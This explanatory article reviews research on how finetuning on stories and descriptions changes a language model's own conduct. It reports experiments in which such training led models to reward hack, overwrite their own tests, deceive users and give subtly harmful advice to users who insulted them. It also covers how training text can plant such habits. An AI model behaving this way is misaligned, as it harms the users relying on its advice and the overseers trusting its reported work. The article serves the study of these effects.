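# When training on stories about characters changes how a language model itself behaves

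## What it means for a story to change the model itself

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training these models first on enormous collections of documents and later on conversations. Fiction appears throughout that training, and although much of it is about people who have nothing to do with computers, it may still affect how the finished assistant treats its users. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained chat models further on short stories about human characters and found that the models then showed some of those characters' habits in ordinary conversations where nobody had asked for a story.

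A model trained on a thousand stories about liars will probably write more convincing liars, which is no cause for alarm. Whether the training also makes it lie to users is a separate question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

### From text predictor to chat assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model on real text and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability than before. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

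loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.1 after "the baker reached for the", that word adds about 2.3 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 0.5, the word adds about 0.7. The same parameters produce all of the model's predictions, so an adjustment that makes one story more likely can also change what the model predicts in unrelated text.

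The first and longest stage is pretraining, on a huge and varied body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Continuing a story well requires some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model writes that David gives her a lukewarm reference, which requires keeping track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

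A developer can make a base model act as a crude assistant without further training by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's next turn. Modern systems standardize this format with a chat template, a set of markers showing where each turn begins. The template usually also allows a system prompt, which RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes as a special first turn. Developers use it for standing instructions, such as to be brief or to play a particular role.

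Many developers now add a midtraining phase between pretraining and the chat stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Its working definition is any intermediate phase that trains on more specialised material mixed with general text, and that is typically shorter than pretraining but longer than what follows. The specialised material is often code or mathematics. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used the phase to train a model on machine-written documents about how it should behave.

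Post-training then turns the text predictor into a product. It usually begins with finetuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset, in this case example dialogues. The loss is the one above, except that developers count only the tokens in the Assistant's turns, so the model learns to produce replies and not the questions that prompt them. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes several answers to a request, a scoring rule rates them (for example, by predicted human approval or by whether code runs), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

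### The Assistant and the first person

The result is a model that reliably plays one part. Marks and colleagues distinguish between the language model, the Assistant character whose turns it predicts, and the deployed system that customers use. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and values people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, and they leave open whether a model might have goals that belong to no character. It is hard to dispute, though, that a single network produces both the Assistant's replies and the lines of any other character a user requests.

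A third-person narrative is text about what a character other than the model says, does, thinks or feels. First-person behaviour is what the model says, chooses or does as itself, when answering as the Assistant. The distinction depends on who is speaking or acting, not on the pronoun. If a user asks for a villain's monologue and the model writes "I will burn the village", the "I" refers to the villain, so the sentence is no evidence about the Assistant.

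The training data doesn't fully separate the story from the Assistant, because the Assistant is the story's author. For each finetuning example, the *Story Imprinting* experimenters paired a short user request for a story about two named people with the whole story as the Assistant's reply, and computed the loss only on that reply. This is one reason they ran their main tests in conversations of several turns, which are quite unlike the single long reply in training. They also finetuned a base model on plain stories, with no user or Assistant in the data.

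### Four results that look alike

Suppose a developer finetunes a chat model on 2,000 stories about a pharmacist named Odile Marsh. Marsh advises her customers carefully until one insults her. After that, she stays calm and friendly but gives subtly bad advice, such as a dose slightly too high or two medicines that should never be taken together. The developer wants to know what training on the stories did to the model. At least four things could have happened, and each needs its own test.

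Each test also needs two models for comparison. One is the same chat model before it trained on any stories. The other has trained on an equal number of neutral stories, with the same shop and pharmacist but no insults or bad advice. (A stricter version would keep the insults but have Marsh still give good advice, to check that rude dialogue alone isn't responsible.) One of the *Story Imprinting* experiments shows why the neutral stories are needed. Before training on stories, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, chose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today 16.3% of the time. After training on stories designed to push it toward the future-focused side, it did so 71.8% of the time. But a control model, trained on stories that argued both positions and tied neither to a particular kind of character, did so 69.2% of the time. On that measure, nearly all of the apparent effect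 came simply from training on stories of this sort.

The least surprising outcome is that the model writes more stories like the ones it trained on. The developer can ask it a thousand times for a story set in a pharmacy and count how many contain an insult followed by harmful advice. The untrained model provides the baseline rate, and the model trained on neutral stories shows whether training on pharmacy scenes alone raises it. A rate higher than both is what the training objective should produce, so it mainly confirms that the training worked.

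The model may also have learned facts about Marsh. To test this, researchers can ask it directly what Odile Marsh does when a customer insults her. The untrained model has never encountered her, so its score measures how well a model can guess. That score may be quite high, since revenge is common in fiction. The neutral-story model has encountered Marsh but never her lapses, so if it also answers correctly, the question itself reveals the answer.

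A model can have nearly perfect recall of this kind and never act on what it recalls. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) finetuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that replies in German. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was much harder. In one version of the experiment, GPT-3, the largest model tested, behaved as described 17% of the time, compared with 2% without finetuning.

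A third possibility is that the Assistant now describes itself as the stories describe Marsh. To test this, the developer opens a fresh chat, with no mention of pharmacies, and asks the Assistant and both comparison models whether they would give worse advice to someone who had insulted them. The developer should also ask how a typical AI assistant would respond to an insult, because a model's answers about itself may really be about AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had twelve models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their actual behaviour (r = 0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). If the Assistant's answer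 about a typical AI assistant has moved as far as its answer about itself, the stories have changed the model's picture of AI assistants, and the change may not be specific to this one.

Finally, the Assistant may act as Marsh does in a task that has nothing to do with her. For example, a user asks how to store petrol for a lawnmower and gets sound advice. The user then insults the Assistant and asks whether the petrol can go in the cupboard beside the boiler. The developer runs many such conversations on varied subjects, keeps the user polite in half of them, and has a judge mark the harmful answers. If training on the stories has changed the Assistant's behavior in this way, harmful answers should be rare with polite users, more common after insults, and more common than in both comparison models after the same insults.

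Two things can be mistaken for a change in the model's conduct. First, the model sometimes responds to an insult with narrative prose, which means it is still writing stories where it should be answering the user. *Story Imprinting* reports rare cases of this and excludes them from its tests of rival characters. Second, the model may simply give in to the user. Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave harmful advice in 2.6% of conversations with rude users before training on any stories and in 5.0% after training on harmless ones. The experimenters read some of the transcripts and found the Assistant retracting safe advice as if the insult were an objection to it.

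A second test therefore used fixed messages, in which the user insults the Assistant's dull prose and then asks it to choose between two neutrally presented options. One user mentions a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen and later asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. Untrained Kimi-K2.6 almost never chose the wrong option on this test. The version trained only on harmless stories still recommended ibuprofen to 12.6% of rude users, often as a fallback if the safer drug failed. Without this control, an experimenter could have attributed such answers to the sabotage in the stories.

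### When self-description and conduct disagree

Only self-description and conduct count as changes in the model itself, because they are the only places where the Assistant speaks or acts in its own voice. The two don't always change together, so asking the model about itself can't replace testing its conduct in hundreds of staged conversations, though it takes far less work.

A model's description of itself can change while its behaviour stays almost the same. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. Prompting the models to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95). Their sycophancy, measured by how often they dropped a moral judgement when a user disagreed, hardly changed (0.03, statistically indistinguishable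 from zero). The study used prompts rather than training, so it doesn't settle how training on stories affects behaviour.

Training a model's own behavior can also change what it says about someone else's, the reverse of the story effect. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without five common ingredients, including garlic and butter. The share of dishes free of all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When the model was asked about a professional chef's ingredients, the share of answers that included any of the five fell from 93% to 36% after finetuning on example recipes and to 14% after reinforcement learning. How well the model described its own habit seemed to depend on the question. Asked to list what it would avoid, it named on average 0.16 of the five after finetuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.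 Both results were worse than guesswork, since the untrained model, which had no such habit, named 0.48. But when asked what it would personally use in a given dish, the trained model gave answers that matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, about ten points better than a guess from each ingredient's usual rate.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It reports that models which finetuning had made broadly harmful also described themselves as more harmful, and that their self-descriptions recovered when further training repaired the behaviour. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found, because they tested whether a model can tell in which situations it will behave worse, which is harder than telling that it has become worse overall. Marsh's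 habit appears only after an insult, so recognising it is the harder kind of task. An Assistant that had taken on the habit might well deny it, especially since Blandfort and Pawar found that models give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general when asked the same questions. For a trait like hers, a model's behaviour is much better evidence than a denial.

With the tests in place, three questions remain. The first is when training on stories changes first-person behaviour, and which characters cause the change. The second is whether the effect resembles what happens to human readers, who can take on a character's feelings and goals for as long as a story lasts. The third is what the effect is good for, and how dangerous it is. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably made its models behave better in tests that looked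 nothing like the stories. Someone could also use stories to try to make a model behave badly.

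## From description to conduct: how models act on what they have only read

A text can convey a habit by example or by description. A transcript in which a chatbot answers an English question in German is an example, and the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" is a description. Researchers call the information in examples procedural and the information in descriptions declarative. Training on examples changes behaviour because the examples are the text that the model learns to produce. Training on the sentence about Pangolin only makes that sentence more probable. If the model then starts answering questions in German, it has turned a statement about behaviour into behaviour, which is called declarative-to-procedural generalization.

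This is one case of a broader ability called out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that is absent from the prompt, without writing down any intermediate steps. For example, suppose a model is asked which river runs through the capital of Chopin's native country and has to answer immediately. If it replies "the Vistula", it has probably combined several facts that aren't in the question, unless it had memorised the answer.

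Stories such as those about Odile Marsh fall between example and description. They quote her in full, but nobody in them is an AI assistant answering a user. Experiments with bare descriptions are useful here because they give the model no dialogue to imitate.

### Seven chatbots that existed only in descriptions

Berglund and colleagues described seven invented chatbots to GPT-3, including Pangolin. Each chatbot had a single task, and the descriptions gave no examples of it. Aardvark responds to a country with its international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The test prompt named one of the chatbots and supplied an input, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would.

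At first, the training data contained one sentence per chatbot, copied 300 times, and accuracy never rose above 6%. The experimenters attributed the difference from the untrained model's 2% to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT write 300 different wordings of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained examples. Training on these paraphrases produced the 17% accuracy mentioned earlier. Adding example dialogues from three further chatbots, whose tasks were not in the test, raised it to 37%, or 42% with the best wording of the test prompt. Without the paraphrases, those extra dialogues made no difference.

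Berglund and colleagues leave open why the paraphrases matter so much. A plausible explanation is that a model can predict the 300th copy of a sentence by memorising its wording, but 300 paraphrases share only their content, so learning it becomes the easiest way to predict them all.

The averages combine very uneven results. In the 37% condition, GPT-3 produced Quokka's phrase essentially every time, antonyms 70% of the time and calling codes 60% of the time, but it practically never answered in German. Quokka's description contained the phrase word for word, so GPT-3 could pass that test by recall alone. The average also depended on the wording of the prompt, falling to about 5% with some versions.

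Caution is also needed because the prompt told the model whom to play, so a German answer from "Pangolin" is a line written for a character and not first-person behaviour. Another experiment comes closer to showing a lasting change in conduct. The team finetuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the same descriptions and then applied reinforcement learning to its film reviews. Positive reviews earned up to one point and answers in German earned ten, though nothing in the prompt mentioned German. After 500 training steps, the model was answering in German 88% of the time. A control model, whose data lacked only the descriptions of Pangolin, never learned to answer in German. The descriptions had led the first model to try German, and the reward then made this a general habit, so the model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

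### Descriptions that conflict with examples

A fully trained assistant has learned from many examples of good behaviour, and a description of bad behaviour has to compete with them. Meinke and Evans (2023) tested this kind of conflict in *Tell, don't show*. They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small assistant from Meta, on dialogues in which it refused every question about an injured or infected body part and gave advice on every broken household object. They also included up to 200 wordings of a statement that contradicted the pattern for particular items, such as that the assistant does answer questions about hips. No dialogue in the training data concerned those items.

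Refusals always began with "Sorry" and advice with "Sure", so the effect of the descriptions is the change they cause in the log-odds of these two words:

effect = s × [log(p₁(Sure) / p₁(Sorry)) − log(p₀(Sure) / p₀(Sorry))]

Here p₁ is the probability from the model trained on both dialogues and descriptions, and p₀ is the probability from a model trained on the dialogues alone. The sign s is +1 where the descriptions favoured advice and −1 where they favoured refusal, so a positive effect means that the model moved toward the description. The average over 20 runs was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from a 1% to a 3% chance of giving advice, but their formula gives a rise from 1% to about 1.8%. In either case, the assistant would still refuse nearly every time.

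A further test used GPT-3 models from 0.4 to 175 billion parameters to see whether the effect grew with model size. The models learned to write profiles of teachers in which, for example, 80% of European teachers were men. They were also trained on statements that nearly all teachers in one European country, which was absent from the profiles, were women. The effect was 0.31 in the smallest model and 0.52 in the largest, a modest gain for a model more than 400 times the size.

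Meinke and Evans tested whether the model had merely linked the words "Italy" and "female" because they appeared together. They wrote descriptions that mentioned only a country's large cities and then asked for teachers from the country. The effect in the largest GPT-3 model fell to 0.22. It was 0.35 when the descriptions used "women" and the profiles required "Female". So the models had picked up some of the meaning, though most of their behaviour still followed the examples.

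### Documents about reward hacking

Those experiments used a few thousand sentences at most. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) used far more text, with documents about Claude, the Assistant character of Anthropic's models. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

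The team used a Claude model to write two sets of documents. The first set (150 million tokens) described a fictional world in which Claude is driven to maximise reward and often cheats to get it. The second (92 million tokens) described a Claude that does what users intend and never cheats. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms, and about equally often, but neither contained an example of it. The team then continued pretraining several base models on one set or the other, a method known as synthetic document finetuning.

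The main test used tasks that tempted a model to cheat, such as a request for a glowing review of a phone with known faults. A second test measured political sycophancy, or whether the model's answers to political questions shifted toward views the user had just expressed. In a third, the model wrote short Python programs after seeing the grading code, which had a flaw that let a program overwrite its own test. The models could first reason on a scratchpad they had been told nobody would read. On the tempting tasks, the two most capable models changed as follows.

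| Measure and model | Before | After "Claude cheats" documents | After "Claude never cheats" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest test model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Behaviour moved in both directions, which rules out the explanation that any text about cheating makes a model cheat. One mid-sized model was an exception and did not cheat more after the first set. The bottom rows show that, as a side effect, even the documents about an honest Claude made models reason about reward somewhat more, probably because some of those documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to earn it.

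After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the layout of answers, the Haiku model trained on text about a cheating Claude was also more sycophantic and deceptive. It tried to overwrite the Python test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of texts, and was the only model to succeed.

More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. The increase in test overwriting disappeared after every method the team tried. The increase in deception also disappeared, except after one version of reinforcement learning, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. The good effects of the honest documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised finetuning on example dialogues.

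Another experiment suggests that suppressed effects may persist. The team took models whose post-training had reduced reasoning about reward to very low levels and placed them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had earlier been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and consider the large volume of text its main weakness.

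### Where finetuning falls short of reading

People who learn that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3 couldn't. The model was finetuned on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it never did, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the data.

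The failure extends to instructions about behaviour. The same team finetuned Llama models on rules for answering particular questions. The models followed over 80% of the rules written as "Answer this question with that answer", but under 7% of those written as "Answer with that when you see this question". If this carries over to fiction, a scene in which a customer insults Marsh and then gets bad advice should affect a model's behaviour more than a character sketch that mentions the bad advice before the insult, because the scene follows the order in which an assistant would meet the situation.

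Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They had more success training on each text both forwards and backwards.

Models easily reverse such facts when they are in the prompt, so the problem is how the information reaches the model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared finetuning with prompting, using the same data and the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model scored close to zero on reversed questions after finetuning on the invented celebrities, but got nearly all of them right when the whole dataset was in its prompt.

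They also built a richer dataset, an encyclopedia of 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense words in place of the real ones. On this dataset, finetuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversals, probably because other facts lead to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some evidence that they are birds, even if it has only read that "birds include eagles". A fact is therefore easier to use when it belongs to a coherent body of knowledge, which could favour a long set of consistent stories over a handful of statements. But when training included only one fact about a category, neither method did well at inferring the others.

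Lampinen and colleagues improved finetuning by giving a model the training documents, having it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and adding these to the finetuning data. In many of the tests, finetuning then matched or beat putting the documents in the prompt. The model can evidently draw the inferences when the documents are in its prompt, and finetuning works much better when the training data states them explicitly.

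### One mechanism for sound and unsound inferences

A model that draws conclusions its training text doesn't state may not be reasoning well. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that correct and false inferences come from the same process, which associates facts that occur together whether or not one explains the other.

Suppose a model is finetuned on text about several people who live in Paris and speak French, and about Raul, who lives in Paris. The model will infer that Raul speaks French. If the people in the text instead live in France and write code in Java, it will infer that Raul, who also lives in France, codes in Java. The experimenters tested five open models on one sensible pairing, cities with languages, and four arbitrary ones, such as professions with favourite colours. They scored each model by the rank it gave the intended answer,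 with 0 for its top choice. The average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for cities and real languages, and mostly between 0.15 and 2 for the arbitrary pairings.

Each pairing had five possible answers, so guessing among them would give an average rank of 2. Most models had therefore learned most of the false rules to some degree, but Qwen-2-7B showed no sign of learning when cities were paired with the wrong languages, ranking the answer at 4.55. Four complete examples per rule were enough to produce the effect.

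To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It stores its associations in the product of two matrices. Training by gradient descent tends to find products with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), and the entries of such matrices are built from a few shared patterns. Using one pattern for all Parisians gives a smaller nuclear norm than using one for those whose language is known and another for the rest. So when the model learns that Raul lives in Paris, it also associates him with French.

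Let m₁ be the number of people per city who appear with both facts, and m₂ the number who appear with the city alone. The proof shows that, for the second group, the score of the expected answer exceeds that of every wrong answer by at least

min(√(m₁/m₂), 1)

on a scale where trained answers lead by at least 1. With one complete example for every three incomplete ones, the lead is at least 0.58. It stays above zero as long as there is a single complete example. If the two matrices are merged into one, the network can represent exactly the same functions, but training then leaves a lead of zero, and the network only memorises. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the rule is true. Real models have many more layers, so the proof supports the explanation without establishing it for them.

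### Cues and the number of steps

The same tendency applies to traits that belong to one character. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on encyclopedia articles, stories and other documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. Ducky explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

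Training on the documents alone changed almost nothing, and the models showed the second trait in 0% of their answers. The team then finetuned them on ordinary questions and answers that displayed only the first, harmless trait. The second trait now appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model, but it didn't appear in models that had never read the documents. Instructing the models in a system prompt to show the harmless trait was also enough to bring out the second, in 45% to 56% of answers. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics, and models finetuned for an interest in chemistry instead expressed hostile ambitions in only 10% of answers. Each figure comes from just ten questions, each asked ten times, but the differences are large.

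A model can hold a description without acting on it until something links the description to the situation at hand. In the experiments with Pangolin, the link was a name in the prompt. In the reward-hacking study, it may have been that the documents were about Claude. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the need for this link with an example from philosophy, in which Brad Pitt has amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He wouldn't go looking for the medicine until he suspected that he was Brad Pitt.

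The number of facts the model must recall in sequence also matters. When the prompt identified Pangolin only by the company that made it, the model had to recall which assistant the company made and then what that assistant's task was. The best accuracy was 9%. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) found that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through finetuning, but could combine one such fact with one they already knew.

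Newer models are considerably better at combining facts from pretraining without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which Greenblatt wrote around the start of 2026, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. The low scores from 2023 are a poor guide to what current models can infer from their general knowledge, but it is less clear whether facts added by finetuning have become equally easy to combine.

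Associations between traits may also extend further than deductions do. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Finetuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document paired that style with whisky.

A description is thus most likely to affect conduct when the training text expresses it in many different ways, when a name, a prompt or later training connects it to the model's situation, and when the model needs only a step or two to get from the description to the conduct. Stories about a pharmacist can easily provide the variety. It is harder to see what would connect Marsh to an assistant answering a question about petrol, so it is surprising that *Story Imprinting* found human characters' habits in ordinary conversations at all.

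## Whether traits pass from story characters to the assistant

The stories in *Story Imprinting*, which appeared in September 2026, contain almost nothing that could connect their characters to an AI system. The characters are all humans with ordinary names and problems. Some characters insult each other, but the instructions for writing those insults forbade any mention of bots, machines or AI. So if the Assistant takes on a character's habit, it isn't because the stories described the Assistant.

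### How the stories are made

A language model writes each story in two steps. It first receives two names, a task and a description of how the characters behave, and writes only their dialogue. It is then prompted to add third-person narration while keeping every exchange. The stories average between 500 and 1,000 words, depending on the dataset.

Writing the dialogue first lets the experimenters change a story's narration while keeping its dialogue fixed. For example, they can narrate the same conversation about spreadsheets twice, once with a helper who seems to enjoy the work and once with a helper who doesn't. If models trained on the two versions behave differently, the narration caused the difference, because the dialogue is the same.

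The request that precedes each story in training gives no hint of the habit under study. In training, the Assistant writes both sides of the conversation, including any insult, whereas in the main tests the user supplies the insult, there is no narrator or named helper, and the subject is new. This makes the test demanding, because a habit must persist through all of these changes to show up. However, most of the text in the stories is one person asking for help and another giving it, much as in a chat.

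### Sabotage after an insult

For the first experiment, Kimi-K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, wrote stories about 140 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or organising an event. In the sabotage stories, the helper gives good advice until the other character suddenly turns abusive, swearing and sneering, with at least one sentence in capital letters. The helper stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The narrator doesn't comment on the change, describe anyone's thoughts or say that the helper is taking revenge. In the benign stories, both characters stay polite and the advice stays good.

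The experimenters assembled three datasets of 6,000 stories each, with 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories and the rest benign. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset four times, using different random seeds, to see how much the results varied by chance. Each run made a single pass through the data, so the models given 100 sabotage stories trained on each one only once.

The test conversations came from the automated tool described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The tool takes a description of a behaviour and invents scenarios that might reveal it. One model then plays the user, and another scores the transcripts. Here the tool produced twelve scenarios, including an insulin dose, a child's fever, a slow database, a mortgage, a circuit breaker that keeps tripping and a dispute over a rental deposit. The training stories covered low-stakes everyday matters, and none involved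 medicine, finance, law or programming.

GPT-4.1 played the user for five turns. In the rude condition, one of its messages from the second turn onward contained swearing, personal contempt and a sentence in capitals. Bloom normally tells the model playing the user to draw out the behaviour being studied, but the experimenters didn't tell GPT-4.1 what that behaviour was, so it wasn't instructed to coax the Assistant into harmful advice. For each model, they ran 60 conversations per scenario in each condition, which gave 720 with rude users and 720 with polite ones. GPT-4.1 also scored the transcripts from 1 to 10, where 5 or more means that following the advice would leave the user worse off.

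Before any finetuning, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice to 0.3% of rude users, or about two in 720, and to no polite ones. Training on benign stories alone raised the rate with rude users to 0.9%. When 100 of the 6,000 stories were sabotage stories, the rate was 16% with rude users and still 0% with polite ones. In one example, the Assistant gives careful advice about a kitchen breaker, then recommends bypassing the breaker after the user insults it. The Assistant usually still identified as an AI and stayed on topic, and the bad advice continued for the rest of the conversation.

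GPT-4.1 played the user, judged the transcripts and was also the model under test, which is a reason to treat the 16% as approximate. Gupta and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 40 transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.1 matched them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They also found that changing the model that plays the user can shift the measured rates substantially. Comparisons between the finetuned models are more reliable, because they all faced the same user and judge. The differences also hold when only scores of 8 or more count, which require confident and clearly harmful advice. The rate is then 9.1% with 100 sabotage stories and 27.5% with 2,000, while the controls stay close to zero.

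Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern when trained on the same datasets, but its baseline was higher because it sometimes withdrew good advice after an insult even without training on sabotage. The experimenters consider this sycophancy rather than malice, which raises the possibility that the sabotage stories merely made the models more eager to placate an angry user.

The test with fixed messages addresses this possibility, because its insult has nothing to do with the advice. Besides the choice of painkiller, users ask whether to read by a scented candle while using supplemental oxygen, whether to stir honey into an eight-month-old's oatmeal, and whether to hire a strobe light despite having photosensitive epilepsy. For each scenario, the experimenters sampled 1,000 replies to the user's first message and continued each one twice, once with a polite message and once with the insult. The table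 gives the rates of harmful advice to rude users in both tests. Ranges show the lowest and highest rates among the four scenarios.

| Model and test | No stories | Benign stories only | 100 sabotage stories | 2,000 sabotage stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, conversations (score of 8 or more) | near 0% | near 0% | 9.1% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, conversations (score of 5 or more) | 2.6% | 5.0% | 18.6% | 59.9% |
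| GPT-4.1, fixed messages | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | 8.4–64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6, fixed messages | near 0% | up to 12.6% | 3.2–21.5% | 12.8–53.1% |

There is strong evidence that training on 2,000 sabotage stories changed the models' conduct. Both models chose the unsafe option at appreciable rates in all four scenarios, even though the user had shown no preference for it. Kimi-K2.6 also recommended it outright, not just as a fallback.

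The result with 100 stories is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations but almost never in the fixed test. Some of that 16% may be the Assistant backing down under pressure. If so, the sabotage stories strengthened that tendency, since benign stories barely produced it. The Assistant also has more chances to give harmful advice in a conversation, which can include up to four replies after the insult, than in the fixed test, which allows only one. The available results can't separate these explanations.

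The habit sometimes appeared without its trigger. In the fixed test, the Kimi-K2.6 model trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the unsafe option to between 2.8% and 9.6% of polite users.

### A dislike shown only in body language

The second experiment used a habit that, unlike sabotage, doesn't show in what the helper says. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote conversations in which one character competently helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a hard time such as losing a job or a pet. Neither character mentions liking or disliking the task. Kimi-K2 then added narration that hints at the helper's attitude through posture, movement and metaphor. In one story, Shan asks how to set up a named range, and Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke before Reese correctly explains how to do it.

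Narration like this can easily state the preference by accident. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore searched every story for passages that did so, and the experimenters discarded any story in which either model found one. The phrase "a posture of someone leaning into unwanted labor" was enough to disqualify a story, but "Her grip tightened on the pen, knuckles pale" was acceptable.

This produced three datasets of 4,000 stories. In one, helpers seem to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, in another the preferences are reversed, and in the third the narration is neutral. After finetuning Kimi-K2.6 on each, again with four seeds, the experimenters asked which of two tasks it would prefer and told it to answer with a single letter. Instead of counting answers, they used the probabilities that the model gave to the two letters:

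score = p(spreadsheet letter) / [p(spreadsheet letter) + p(support letter)]

This score is an average over all 400 pairings of 20 spreadsheet tasks with 20 support tasks, with each pair presented in both orders. The untrained model scored 36% and the model trained on neutral stories scored 43%. Training on stories about helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets raised the score to 66%, while training on stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them lowered it to 16%. No character in the stories chooses between two tasks, so the models generalized to these choices from descriptions of the helpers' hands.

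The preference also spread to kinds of task that the stories didn't include. The experimenters got the same result when they repeated the procedure with Latin and botany. The table shows how often Kimi-K2.6 chose the first task in each pair, depending on whether the helpers in its training stories had seemed to like or dislike the analytical subject. That subject is spreadsheets in the first four rows and Latin in the last four.

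| Choice | Helpers liked it | Helpers disliked it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets or emotional support (in the stories) | 66% | 16% | 50 |
| Logic puzzles or comforting books and films | 61% | 32% | 29 |
| Board-game strategy or heartfelt writing | 41% | 24% | 17 |
| Investing or gifts and celebrations | 50% | 37% | 13 |
| Latin or botany (in the stories) | 81% | 22% | 59 |
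| Ancient Greek or zoology | 84% | 28% | 56 |
| Cryptography or mushrooms | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Linguistics or geology | 77% | 62% | 15 |

The effect is nearly as large for Ancient Greek as for Latin and much smaller for more distant subjects. In at least one case, a liking carried over to a related subject but a dislike barely did. The model trained on neutral stories chose logic puzzles 36% of the time, compared with 61% after training on stories about liking spreadsheets and 32% after training on stories about disliking them.

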